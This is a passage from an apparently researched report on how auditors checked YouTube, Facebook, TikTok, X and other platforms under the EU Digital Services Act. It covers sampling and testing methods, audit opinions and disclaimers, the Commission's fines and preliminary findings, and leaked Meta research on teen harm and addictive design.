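The auditor must reach its conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which the European Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. To plan the work, it estimates three risks for each obligation. Inherent risk comes from the nature of the service and the rule. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or correct a false or missing statement. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Accountants often combine them like this:

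audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The Delegated Regulation does not prescribe this formula, but the formula shows why internal controls matter so much. Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5% and estimates inherent risk at 80%. If control risk is 50%, detection risk can be no higher than 12.5%, so the auditor has to test thoroughly. If the auditor trusts the controls and estimates control risk at 10%, detection risk can be as high as 62.5%, and much lighter testing is enough.

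In the YouTube audit, EY treated an obligation as unmet if a control worked for less than 95% of the period, if the error rate exceeded 5%, or if it found another material problem. When it had evidence from several controls or other checks, it typically sampled 25 items from a group of more than 250, and five from a group of fewer than 25. When it relied on one control or on direct checks alone, it either enlarged the sample, for example to 60 items, or did more work. After one apparently random failure in a sample of 25, it tested at least 15 more items.

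If 5% of all items broke a rule, a random sample of 60 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. A random sample of 25 would miss them all 28% of the time, so finding no violations in a sample that size is weak evidence of compliance by itself.

EY drew these samples from items such as alerts, emails and newly launched features, not from views of content. A 5% tolerance is reasonable for automatic receipts that sometimes arrive late, but it would be useless as a limit on harmful content, which made up only 0.2% of views in the watch-time example. EY nevertheless applied the same numerical threshold to the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks, where auditors could flag a small but dangerous share only under the clause about other material problems.

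### When an auditor must test the algorithm

The Delegated Regulation distinguishes tests from "substantive analytical procedures". In a test, the auditor measures, experiments or otherwise checks how something works. In an analytical procedure, the auditor studies information, such as logs or documents, and infers whether the company complies.

Auditors must always test the company's internal controls and apply analytical procedures to every obligation, including those that involve algorithms. They have to test the algorithm itself only if they have "reasonable doubts" or consider a test necessary. Doubts can come from the auditor's own judgement, official reports and guidance, or events during the audit. The recitals, which explain the rules but do not create duties by themselves, set a higher standard by stating that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests. They suggest simulated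 environments, scraping and deliberate attempts to make a system fail.

The amount of testing therefore depends largely on how readily an auditor doubts the company. Holznagel asks how anyone could lack reasonable doubts about recommender systems after years of research, journalism and whistleblower disclosures. The Delegated Regulation's list of grounds for doubt is not exhaustive, so an auditor could rely on such evidence. But the auditor decides whether there is reasonable doubt, and every extra test takes time and money.

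### How EY examined Facebook and YouTube

The DSA requires a platform to confirm that it has received a user's notice about illegal content. In its Facebook audit, EY tested this by inspecting a single submission and saw that Facebook had sent an automatic receipt. One case can be enough if the same code handles every notice and the company controls changes to that code, but not for a recommender system, whose output differs from user to user. Holznagel notes that readers cannot tell whether EY tried different interfaces or dummy accounts. Under an earlier German law, by contrast, evaluators sent platforms many notices and observed the response.

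EY reported much more technical work on YouTube. To check the controls over recommendations, it:

1. went through the settings that let users delete or switch off their watch and search history;
2. read the code that disables recommendations based on profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's behaviour);
3. compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings;
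4. compared a recommender system's code and documentation with the public list of its main parameters, such as watch history, likes and survey responses;
5. inspected dashboards that track the system's performance.

Comparing the outputs tests more than whether a button exists. But EY did not state how many accounts it used, how much the recommendations changed or how long the change lasted. It also said it examined the documentation and code of "a recommender system", in the singular, explaining that Google manages these systems through common processes.

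EY finished its checks of most obligations by asking managers whether anything significant had changed since its first walkthrough, and they said no. In the 2020 election study, this kind of question failed to bring out the details of Facebook's emergency measures. EY also had evidence from inspecting code and the controls over changes to it, but managers might not count a ranking change as "significant" if the product team considers it routine.

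### The same obligations, audited differently

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, focusing on duties that an auditor cannot properly check from documents alone.

| Obligation | EY on YouTube | EY on Facebook and Instagram | KPMG on TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls over recommendations | Compared outputs before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the controls worked throughout the period |
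| No advertising to minors based on profiling | Inspected an age-estimation model and advertising logs | Accepted users' stated age; Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors | Left TikTok's ability to determine age unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
| No advertising based on profiling with sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could choose only from permitted targeting options | Noted that the contract made the advertiser's side responsible for its data | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

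KPMG's admission about TikTok may reflect a stricter question rather than a worse product. KPMG asked whether the controls had kept working while the recommender systems changed, whereas Facebook could pass EY's check if the option was available on the day EY checked.

The DSA also requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. On YouTube, EY switched off the relevant settings and concluded from the results that recommendations no longer relied on profiling. Holznagel reports that campaign groups had complained that the choice on Facebook and Instagram was "non-sticky", meaning it did not last. EY did not mention the problem. A tester could have found it by choosing the unprofiled feed, closing the app and opening it again.

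Other audits of recommender systems differed just as much. Chapman reports that Pinterest's auditor used documentation and code to check that opting out of profiling affected the system. Snapchat's auditor took a sample of recommender systems and checked that Snap had tested and approved them under its own policies. This shows that Snap followed its process, but it doesn't show what users saw. X's auditor had planned substantive testing but lacked the resources for it.

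The checks on advertising to minors depend heavily on who counts as a minor. The DSA bans profiling-based advertising when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. EY examined logs of the ads Google served to users who had declared they were under 18 or whom its model had classified as minors. This method can cover far more users than any set of sock-puppet accounts, but it cannot find violations involving a 15-year-old whom the model took for an adult. Solarova and colleagues point out that EY called the model reasonably accurate without giving an accuracy rate or explaining how it had checked. Meta's approach has a similar gap, since a child who lies about their age counts as an adult.

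None of the methods for sensitive data rules out indirect targeting. A platform may stop advertisers from selecting people with diabetes but still let them select people interested in sugar-free recipes and glucose monitors. To find out whether this matters, an auditor would have to compare the people who received an advertisement with those who did not.

Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports. Confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests, and the researchers could not check whether the auditors did everything they reported. Still, a narrower comparison supports the same conclusion. Annabell's *DSA Audits* examines how auditors of eight platforms checked one fairly simple duty, to let influencers label paid content. The only procedure common to all eight audits was asking the company's staff how the process worked. In five audits, the auditors inspected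 the label's code. Deloitte's sample for LinkedIn was a single video showing how to reach the tool. The level of detail varied even among EY's five audits, so the differences do not come only from firms' house styles.

Solarova and colleagues would add sock-puppet audits to the existing methods. In their example, automated accounts posing as users aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 would use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and researchers would count the advertisements that matched each account's interests. If minors did not receive significantly fewer matching advertisements than adults, the researchers would conclude that the platform profiles minors. That conclusion could be wrong, because a small experiment can miss a real difference and a platform can match an advertisement to the video on screen without profiling the viewer. The accounts would still show what the live system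 does over several weeks, which a single check of a setting cannot.

### Checking the procedure and checking the risks

Suppose the video app lists "repeated exposure to sad videos" as a risk, rates it low and has a committee approve the rating. An auditor who checks the procedure confirms that the list, the rating and the approval exist and follow the company's manual. Checking the substance means testing whether the low rating is correct, perhaps by counting the teenagers who watched more than 20 sad videos in a row, and looking for risks that the company left out.

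The Delegated Regulation requires the auditor to analyse how the company identified its risks and "whether the risks are appropriately identified". The auditor must also compare how the company addressed the risks before and after it introduced each mitigation, and assess whether the mitigations are effective. If the auditor made this comparison with prevalence data, it could estimate the share of harmful views that a mitigation prevents, a figure outsiders usually lack.

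EY's work on YouTube's risk assessment tended to focus on procedure. EY read the manual, the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons for each rating, and asked why Google considered some risks not applicable. It inspected minutes to see whether senior managers had spent enough time on the subject. The Delegated Regulation also requires the auditor to ask whether the company tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. To check this, EY looked at invitations, attendance records and blog posts from events with expert organisations, though attendance records don't show whether anyone's objection changed a rating.

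EY judged the ratings appropriate, so it considered their substance to some extent. But Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned the scoring criteria or formed its own view of YouTube's risks. EY also recommended that Google document its ratings well enough for an auditor to redo them, which suggests that the existing records did not always allow an independent check.

The same weakness affected new features. On 7 February 2024, more than five months into the audited period, Google formalised its policy for deciding which features need a risk assessment before launch. Its managers told EY that no feature launched during the period had needed one. EY asked about a sample of features and accepted the explanations, but recommended that Google keep written evidence of such decisions. Without that evidence, an auditor has to rely on reasons given after the launch by a company that had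 an interest in launching.

EY could not judge whether YouTube's new mitigations worked because Google had not finished validating any of the enhanced measures it planned in response to its first risk assessment. EY reported "no instances to test" but still gave a positive conclusion. For Facebook, EY reached no conclusion on the central risk duties because the Commission was investigating them. X was under a similar investigation, but FTI examined its risk assessments anyway and reported seeing no evidence that X had conducted them "in a robust and effective way".

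### What auditors saw and what they published

The auditor writes its report without interference from the company, using a template to record the criteria, methods, evidence and conclusions for each obligation. The company sends the report to the Commission and the national regulator. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the company must publish the report three months after the audit ends. It may first remove confidential information. If the auditor recommends changes, the company also reports on how it will respond.

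The YouTube report shows that EY saw a good deal that outsiders cannot, but it gives few of the results.

| What EY reported examining | What a reader cannot learn |
|---|---|
| Documentation and code of a recommender system | The ranking weights, and how they changed |
| Recommendations before and after a change of settings | The number of accounts and the size of the difference |
| Code and dashboards of the age-estimation model | How many minors the model takes for adults |
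| Logs of advertisements served to known or suspected minors | The period covered and the number of advertisements |
| Risk scoring criteria, thresholds and reasons | Whether another assessor would reach the same scores |
| A sample of newly launched features | Which features they were, and why each was low-risk |
| Minutes of management meetings | Which objections managers heard or rejected |

EY's account of its work on the risk assessment refers generally to "test results" but mentions no A/B experiments or prevalence figures, which trust and safety teams use to decide whether a ranking change is safe. Chapman likewise found little sign that auditors of recommender systems had used platforms' existing data on users' behaviour and experience. EY may have seen such data, but readers cannot check how it interpreted them.

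### The auditors' case

The auditors can fairly reply that the rules are vague. The law sets no numerical thresholds for "appropriate", "proportionate" or "diligently", and when the first audits began there was little official guidance and no fine or court ruling showing how to apply these terms. An auditor who decided how many sad videos are too many would be making policy. Two firms might also set different limits and reach opposite conclusions about the same feed. Solarova and colleagues accept that rigid standards could be a poor fit for some platforms and soon become outdated.

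Liability gives auditors another reason to be cautious. Companies that break the DSA face large fines, so they may dispute an auditor's unfavourable interpretation of an unclear term. People who rely on a favourable report may also blame the auditor if it proves wrong. EY wrote that its YouTube report was only for Google and the regulators, that nobody else should use it, and that EY was not responsible for Google's interpretation of the law. This wording limits who could claim to have relied on the report. EY also had to audit five Google services in the first year, which Google's managers described as a strenuous challenge.

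These arguments justify caution about legal and moral judgements, but they do not explain why the reports contain so few measurements. An auditor can publish the error rate of an age-estimation model without settling the meaning of "reasonable certainty", and can report that a setting resets when someone reopens the app without having a theory of user autonomy. A regulator could then interpret those facts.

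### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The second round of audits, published in late 2025, covered 23 services, up from 19. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's magazine Compact, reports that the scope also widened. Five of the seven platforms that had signed an EU code of conduct on hate speech included their commitments under the code in their 2025 audit reports. For 2025–26, auditors were due to add a code on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data.

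The Commission's July 2025 guidance on protecting minors is the change most likely to affect the standard of testing. In it, the Commission no longer accepts self-declared age as sufficient. Auditors can use the guidance to challenge a company's own benchmarks, but it isn't binding, and it concerns the general duty to protect minors rather than the ban on profiling them for advertisements.

There is much less evidence that auditors tested algorithms more deeply. The second-round audit of the Google Play app store (Google, 2025) has the same basic structure as the first YouTube report. X's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) has an appendix on the nature, timing and results of each test, but a superficial test can be described in this way too. The figures that Compact takes from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compare the auditors' conclusions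 and do not measure how thoroughly the auditors tested.

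## What an audit opinion covers and what it leaves out

The audit reports contain few measurements, so most readers have to rely on the auditors' conclusions. A company can truthfully say that its auditor found it compliant with the duty to assess systemic risks. The value of that statement depends on which period and obligation the auditor judged, and on what the auditor chose not to judge.

### Three conclusions and a disclaimer

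The DSA allows three conclusions on each obligation. "Positive" means the auditor is reasonably sure the company complied. "Positive with comments" means the company complied, but the auditor wants something improved or has remarks about the company's own benchmark. "Negative" means the company did not comply. An auditor that cannot reach any of these conclusions gives a disclaimer of opinion and must explain why.

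The auditor then combines the conclusions into an overall opinion. The accounting firm BDO, which audited X in the second round, states in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* that the overall opinion is positive only if every conclusion is positive, and that a single negative conclusion makes it negative.

This rule makes the overall opinion almost useless for comparing companies, because a company that sends some receipts late and a company that never looked for risks to children would both get a negative opinion. In the second round, auditors gave negative conclusions on only 6% of obligations, but KPMG counted negative overall opinions for 19 of the 23 services. If a company had 75 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, its chance of passing them all would be 0.94^75, or about 1%.

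BDO gave X an overall opinion of "Negative (Qualified)" because it could not judge ten obligations that the European Commission was investigating. It reached no negative conclusion on any single obligation and would otherwise have given an overall opinion of "positive with comments". For Facebook and Instagram, which were also under investigation, the auditor gave no overall opinion. Readers therefore have to look at the individual conclusions.

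### Period, obligation and subject matter

BDO's conclusions on X cover the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO warned against projecting them into the future, because digital services can change quickly. They may not apply, for example, to the rewritten recommender system that X published in January 2026.

Some duties may also never arise during the period. X reported no occurrences for 14 obligations, including the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, which is surprising for a network of its size. For these 14, BDO assessed how X had designed its processes but did not test whether they worked. BDO's 75 requirements therefore break down as follows:

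- 51 received a positive conclusion, with or without comments;
- 14 received only an assessment of the design;
- 10 received no conclusion because of the Commission's investigations.

Each conclusion covers one numbered paragraph of the law, so a company can receive a positive conclusion for its record keeping even if its risk assessment is poor. In the second round, 87% of services received a positive conclusion on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments (Article 34(3)), but only 32% received one on the assessment itself (Article 34(1)).

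An audit conclusion may cover only part of a system, as it did with Facebook's system for reporting illegal content. EY checked that Facebook sent users a receipt for their reports, but gave no conclusion on whether the reporting tool was easy to use, because the Commission was investigating it. In November 2026, Meta settled that case by agreeing to let users in the EU report illegal content in two clicks, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026).

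The most important limit is that an audit opinion can exclude the algorithms. In its YouTube audit, EY gave no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. He calls EY's statement a white flag and argues that an auditor who suspects a problem with an algorithm should test it.

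EY may have meant the statement only as a warning that it had not certified the whole system. It said that it had examined certain aspects of the algorithms as far as it needed to judge compliance, and it compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings.

Even so, it limits what readers can conclude from a positive opinion on the duties to assess and mitigate risks. For the hypothetical video app, such an opinion would support the claim that the company had a documented method, rated its risks under that method and linked them to mitigations. It would also mean that the auditor found no material fault in the evidence it examined. It would not show that the recommender system avoids sending teenagers long runs of sad videos, or that any mitigation shortens those runs.

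### The results on risk assessment and mitigation

John Albert, of the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, reviewed all 19 first-round reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* He found that auditors mostly checked that companies had a formal process and that their paperwork matched the law. Only X received any negative conclusions under Articles 34 and 35. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers because the Commission was investigating them. The other 14 services received positive conclusions, some with comments.

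The comments were generally vague. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch. They did not say any particular feature should have had one, which would have required them to decide what counts as a "critical impact" on systemic risks.

KPMG's figures for the second round show much the same pattern:

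| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how recommender systems and other factors influence those risks, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

With so few services, 5% is one company. Among the services that received a conclusion, about 94% passed the audit of their duty to identify and assess risks.

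Auditors were much harsher about some other duties. Platforms must tell people who report illegal content what they have decided and how to challenge the decision. On that duty, 43% of conclusions were negative, up from 15% the year before. One auditor also failed a platform for manipulative design because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers. Auditors are evidently willing to fail the companies that pay them, so the high pass rate on systemic risk is probably due more to the lack of a clear standard than to general leniency.

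Between the two rounds, negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% across all obligations, and to zero on the duties specific to recommender systems. KPMG, which audits some of these companies, describes this as a steady improvement. Companies may well have fixed problems that the first auditors found. But the second round covered a different set of services, and one of the strictest auditors was replaced. X received several negative conclusions from that auditor in the first round and none from its replacement, BDO.

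KPMG's counting method can also affect the figures. Wikipedia went from being the only service with no negative conclusions to having the highest share of them. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every obligation in the article.

A negative audit opinion does not by itself oblige a company to change its product, because the company may instead explain why it rejects a recommendation. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had kept the same auditor after the first negative opinion but had not changed its policy.

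Scott and Jahangir caution that the 2026 documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. In its new risk assessment, for instance, X acknowledges that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as content made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images.

### Why auditors withhold a conclusion

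EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition which advises auditors that they should often give no conclusion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating. The Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen, so the auditor cannot be sure its own evidence is sufficient. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

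The advice leaves major obligations out of an audit's conclusions. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Both lists included the main duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks and the general duty to protect minors.

Holznagel finds no legal basis for this. Article 37 tells auditors to assess compliance and makes no explicit exception for obligations under investigation. He considers several other defences and rejects each of them:

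- **Confidentiality.** The law lets a company remove sensitive information from the public version of a report. That would justify redacting a conclusion, but not failing to reach one.
- **Lack of cooperation.** An auditor might have a case if the company had withheld evidence because of the investigation. EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully.
- **Self-incrimination.** Companies have only a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In Holznagel's view, it would at most stop a regulator from using the information to impose a fine. The auditors did not raise this defence anyway.

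The Delegated Regulation accepts that auditors will sometimes be unable to reach a conclusion. But the auditors' argument would apply to any obligation, because somebody else might always hold contrary evidence, and reasonable assurance has never meant certainty. Holznagel would even count the opening of an investigation as grounds for "reasonable doubts" about an algorithm, which would lead to more testing.

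Auditors' fear of contradicting the Commission is easier to understand, but an auditor of AliExpress could still report, for example, how many illegal products reappeared after removal. Albert noted after the second round that the Commission had not formally addressed whether these disclaimers are lawful.

### How X changed its auditor

X's first audit departed from the industry's advice on how to handle an investigation. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. FTI, which is outside the coalition, started work in March 2024 and adopted its report that August. The audit covered the year from 24 August 2023.

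FTI gave negative conclusions on Articles 34(2) and 35(1). It found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data influenced systemic risks. X told FTI that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but could not produce the document. FTI therefore could not verify that X had created or kept the supporting records, and gave no conclusion on whether X had kept them.

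FTI also criticised X for assessing its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a mitigation. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI pointed out that leaving such posts online could also create risks, and expected X to weigh both effects. An auditor could not find this problem just by checking that each risk has a mitigation listed next to it.

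FTI's standard was not especially demanding. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) defines reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits. The audit failed X on some points but found, for instance, that X promptly confirmed users' reports of illegal content.

X accepted some of the recommendations and rejected others. In its reply, the *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X said it had repaired a confusing contact page and planned to explain its moderation tools better. FTI had also seen signs that X enforced its rules differently for accounts with many followers or certain checkmarks, and recommended a consistent process. X rejected this recommendation, replying that context matters and that posts by widely followed accounts need faster moderation because they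 can spread further.

X carried out none of FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the scope of its duties was uncertain, that the Commission was still investigating, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. Albert accepts that the Commission might read the law differently from FTI, but considers this a weak excuse for ignoring the findings. X could have produced the missing assessment or examined both effects of its policy without knowing how the Commission would rule.

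X then hired BDO, which followed the coalition's advice. BDO said it had not obtained enough documentation on the reasons for the Commission's proceedings, or the standards behind them, to plan its tests. It therefore gave no conclusion on ten obligations, including the two that X had failed. The ten also covered deceptive design, the advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. The Commission fined X over these issues three months after BDO's report.

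Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The DSA does not require companies to keep the same auditor, and some other EU rules make them rotate auditors to protect independence. X may have had ordinary commercial reasons for switching, but with the switch it went from two negative conclusions to none, and nobody had to show that it had fixed the problems.

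These disclaimers also take away the audits' advantage of being faster than the regulator. FTI reported on X's risk management a little over five months after starting its audit. The Commission had still not ruled on X's risk management duties when it fined the company in December 2025, two years after opening its case.

### Opinions compared with enforcement

Since the first audits, the Commission has fined Temu and AliExpress over their systemic risk assessments. It has also issued several preliminary findings, to which the companies concerned can still reply.

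| Service | Auditor's conclusion on Articles 34 and 35 | Commission's finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | None in the 2023–24 audit, because of the investigation | Inadequate assessment and mitigation of illegal products, based partly on the 2023 and 2024 risk assessments | Final, July 2026: €550 million fine |
| Temu | No published audit by December 2025 | Inadequate 2024 assessment of illegal products | Final, May 2026: €200 million fine |
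| Facebook and Instagram | None in the 2023–24 audit, because of the investigation | Inadequate assessment and mitigation of under-age use, addictive design and scam advertisements | Preliminary, April, July and December 2026 |

The European Commission fined AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, for failing to assess and mitigate the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), AliExpress had overestimated how well its software detected illegal products and underestimated its moderators' workload. Its recommender and advertising systems promoted many such products before moderators removed them, but AliExpress had not properly assessed how these systems made the problem worse.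 Sellers could also get around its checks by listing goods in the wrong category.

KPMG's audit of AliExpress for 2023–24 overlaps with the period the Commission examined before fining the company €550 million. The Commission relied on AliExpress's risk assessments for 2023 and 2024 and found that the breaches lasted until at least June 2025, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*. KPMG had a legal right to the company's data, so it could have compared the number of moderators with their workload and counted how often removed products came back. AliExpress said it had invested substantial resources in risk assessment and mitigation, Fortune (2026) reported. It plans to appeal, arguing that the fine is disproportionate and ignores its improvements.

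Temu, another Chinese marketplace, came under the strictest rules in 2024, and its first audit report was due in 2025. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) identifies three main faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. The assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu's own service, seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and did not properly assess how Temu's recommender system and paid influencers could spread them.

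An independent testing organisation bought products from Temu on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child. The testers chose which categories to buy, so their results do not measure the share of all Temu's products that are illegal, but they were still good evidence against Temu's low estimate. The testers did not need access to the company's records, though the Commission needed the risk assessment to show that Temu had got the estimate wrong.

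All the findings against Meta are preliminary. In April 2026 the European Commission objected that Meta's risk assessment did not match evidence that around 10–12% of children under 13 in the EU use its platforms (SCL, *European Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of DSA*). In July it found that Meta had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations affect users' wellbeing (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)). The Commission's evidence included Meta's internal data and documents, which an auditor can also demand.

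On 3 December the European Commission added scam advertisements, which it says Facebook and Instagram users in the EU have seen billions of times. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission objects that Meta identified the risk but failed to learn from experience, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. An auditor could have checked much of this by comparing each year's assessment with the next. EY was well placed to do so because it had audited Facebook from the start.

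The Commission did not contradict a positive audit opinion on systemic risk in any of these cases, because the auditors had not published one. The lack of contradictions is poor evidence that the auditors were accurate, since withholding conclusions wherever the Commission is investigating removes most of the cases in which its findings could prove them wrong.

Two pornography sites offer a more direct test, on the protection of minors. In March 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that both Pornhub and Stripchat let minors in if they clicked to say they were over 18, according to The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law for failing to keep children*. In the 2025 audit round, FTI had failed Pornhub on protecting minors, while Stripchat was the only service to receive a fully positive audit.

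If the Commission confirms its findings, Stripchat's auditor will have passed a practice that the Commission considers illegal. That conclusion calls for caution because the Commission published its guidance against self-declared age only in July 2025, too late to help auditors for most of that round. Its findings may also rest on evidence from after the audited period.

### How much a positive opinion should change one's mind

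An opinion is informative if auditors give it much more often to good systems than to bad ones. Suppose that half of all platforms have adequate systems for assessing risk, and that auditors give a positive opinion to 95% of the adequate systems and 80% of the inadequate ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Of 200 platforms, 95 adequate and 80 inadequate ones would receive a positive opinion. The chance that a platform with a positive opinion is adequate would be:

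95 / (95 + 80) = 54%

A reader who started at 50% would have learned very little. A negative opinion would be much more informative. It would go to 5 adequate platforms and 20 inadequate ones, so the chance that a platform receiving one was adequate would drop to 20%. A disclaimer given only because of an investigation would leave the reader at 50%, unless the investigation itself was a reason to change that estimate.

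Better tests would help mainly by catching more of the inadequate systems:

| Inadequate systems that receive a positive opinion | Chance that a system is adequate after a positive opinion | Chance that it is adequate after a negative opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |

The pass rates cannot show which row is closest to reality. In the first round, 14 of the 15 services that received conclusions on systemic risk passed, or 93%. The rates in the top row would produce a similar figure, 87.5%. But auditors would also pass nearly every company if nearly all of them had adequate systems. To distinguish between these two explanations, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of the systems that passed, including those of companies the Commission has no reason to suspect.

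A second positive opinion a year later would raise the chance only from 54% to 59%, even if the two audits made their mistakes independently. An auditor who accepts the same company manual each year will probably miss the same fault again, so the real gain would be smaller.

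## What court files and leaks have shown about internal reviews

Statutory auditors can demand internal records but publish little of what they see. Most of what the public knows about how platforms respond to their own safety research therefore comes from the 2021 Facebook leak and US lawsuits.

### The 2021 disclosures

Besides material on the dispute over downstream MSI, the documents that Frances Haugen leaked included studies from 2019 in which company researchers asked teenagers how Instagram made them feel. One in five said it made them feel worse about themselves, according to *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that US school districts filed against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. Meta had not published these results.

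Some of the figures are easy to misread. Of the teenagers who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling started on Instagram, which is a much smaller group than 41% of all teenagers. The figure also relies on the teenagers' own accounts, and people can be wrong about what caused a feeling.

Meta responded by releasing annotated versions of the slides, which the school districts say were designed to play down the conclusions. Some of the researchers were angry. One complained privately that the company was "making us sound incompetent". Another accepted that Meta had to contest the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility internally.

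Outsiders could have surveyed teenagers themselves, but they could not have discovered that Meta already had such results or how it weighed them. The leaked files on "Project Daisy", a plan to hide the number of likes on posts, similarly revealed motives that users could not have learned from seeing the like counts disappear. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, the company wanted to reduce teenagers' anxiety and improve its own reputation.

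### What kind of evidence a lawsuit produces

In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents. Lawyers then pick the passages that help their case. The school districts' brief, which runs to more than 200 pages, became public in November 2025. The Meta documents it cited were still secret then, so readers could not check the quotations in context. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reported that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the districts relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". Stone said Meta objected to how much the districts wanted to unseal, not to all unsealing.

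The documents also differ in quality. A reader can judge a survey by its sample and questions, but a chat message is much weaker evidence. According to The Markup's *'We're basically pushers'*, a user experience specialist at Meta wrote to a colleague about Instagram, "IG is a drug", and added, "We're basically pushers". The message shows that an employee was alarmed, but it doesn't measure Instagram's effect on users.

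In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted part of the same exchange in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Meta had asked her to reject claims by 29 states without a trial. When deciding such a request, a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the opposing side, in this case the states. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a jury could reasonably find Meta's denials about addictive design untrue, but she did not decide whether they were.

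### The audit that Facebook never held

In autumn 2018, Facebook researchers proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use. Documents that a court released in February 2026 revealed the plan, as Duffy reported for CNN in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show*. The researchers wanted to examine autoplay, notifications about likes and endless scrolling, and to bring in outside experts for credibility. They suggested Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist and critic of the industry. Some staff worried that Harris might recommend changes that product teams would refuse to make.

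The researchers had only a hypothesis that some features "promote frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors" and leave people feeling dependent on Facebook. A separate document on communications listed reasons to go ahead, such as answering extreme claims in the press and heading off regulation. It also listed a possible drawback, a loss of engagement. Facebook never held the audit. Staff had clearly considered the loss of engagement, but that does not prove it was why the audit didn't happen.

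That year, the company told the BBC that "at no stage does wanting something to be addictive factor into" its design process. The proposal does not contradict this, since a feature can encourage compulsive use without anyone wanting it to, but the company's own researchers thought the matter serious enough to investigate.

In May 2019 Facebook published a survey of 20,000 US users. It estimated that about 3% had "problematic use", meaning they felt unable to control their use and that it harmed their sleep, work or relationships. According to the school districts' brief, the internal results showed "severe" problematic use at 3.1% and "mild" at 55%, but the published paper called 3.1% "an upper bound". Previn Warren, a lead lawyer for the districts, told The Markup that this was a lie.

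The dispute is largely about the definition. If only severe cases count, 3.1% may be a fair estimate. But readers who saw it called an "upper bound" would not guess that more than half of users had reported milder problems. Later in 2019, company researchers revised their questions, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and arrived at 12.5%. The districts say that Meta never published this figure. Because the questions and the population both changed, the two surveys cannot show whether the problem grew.

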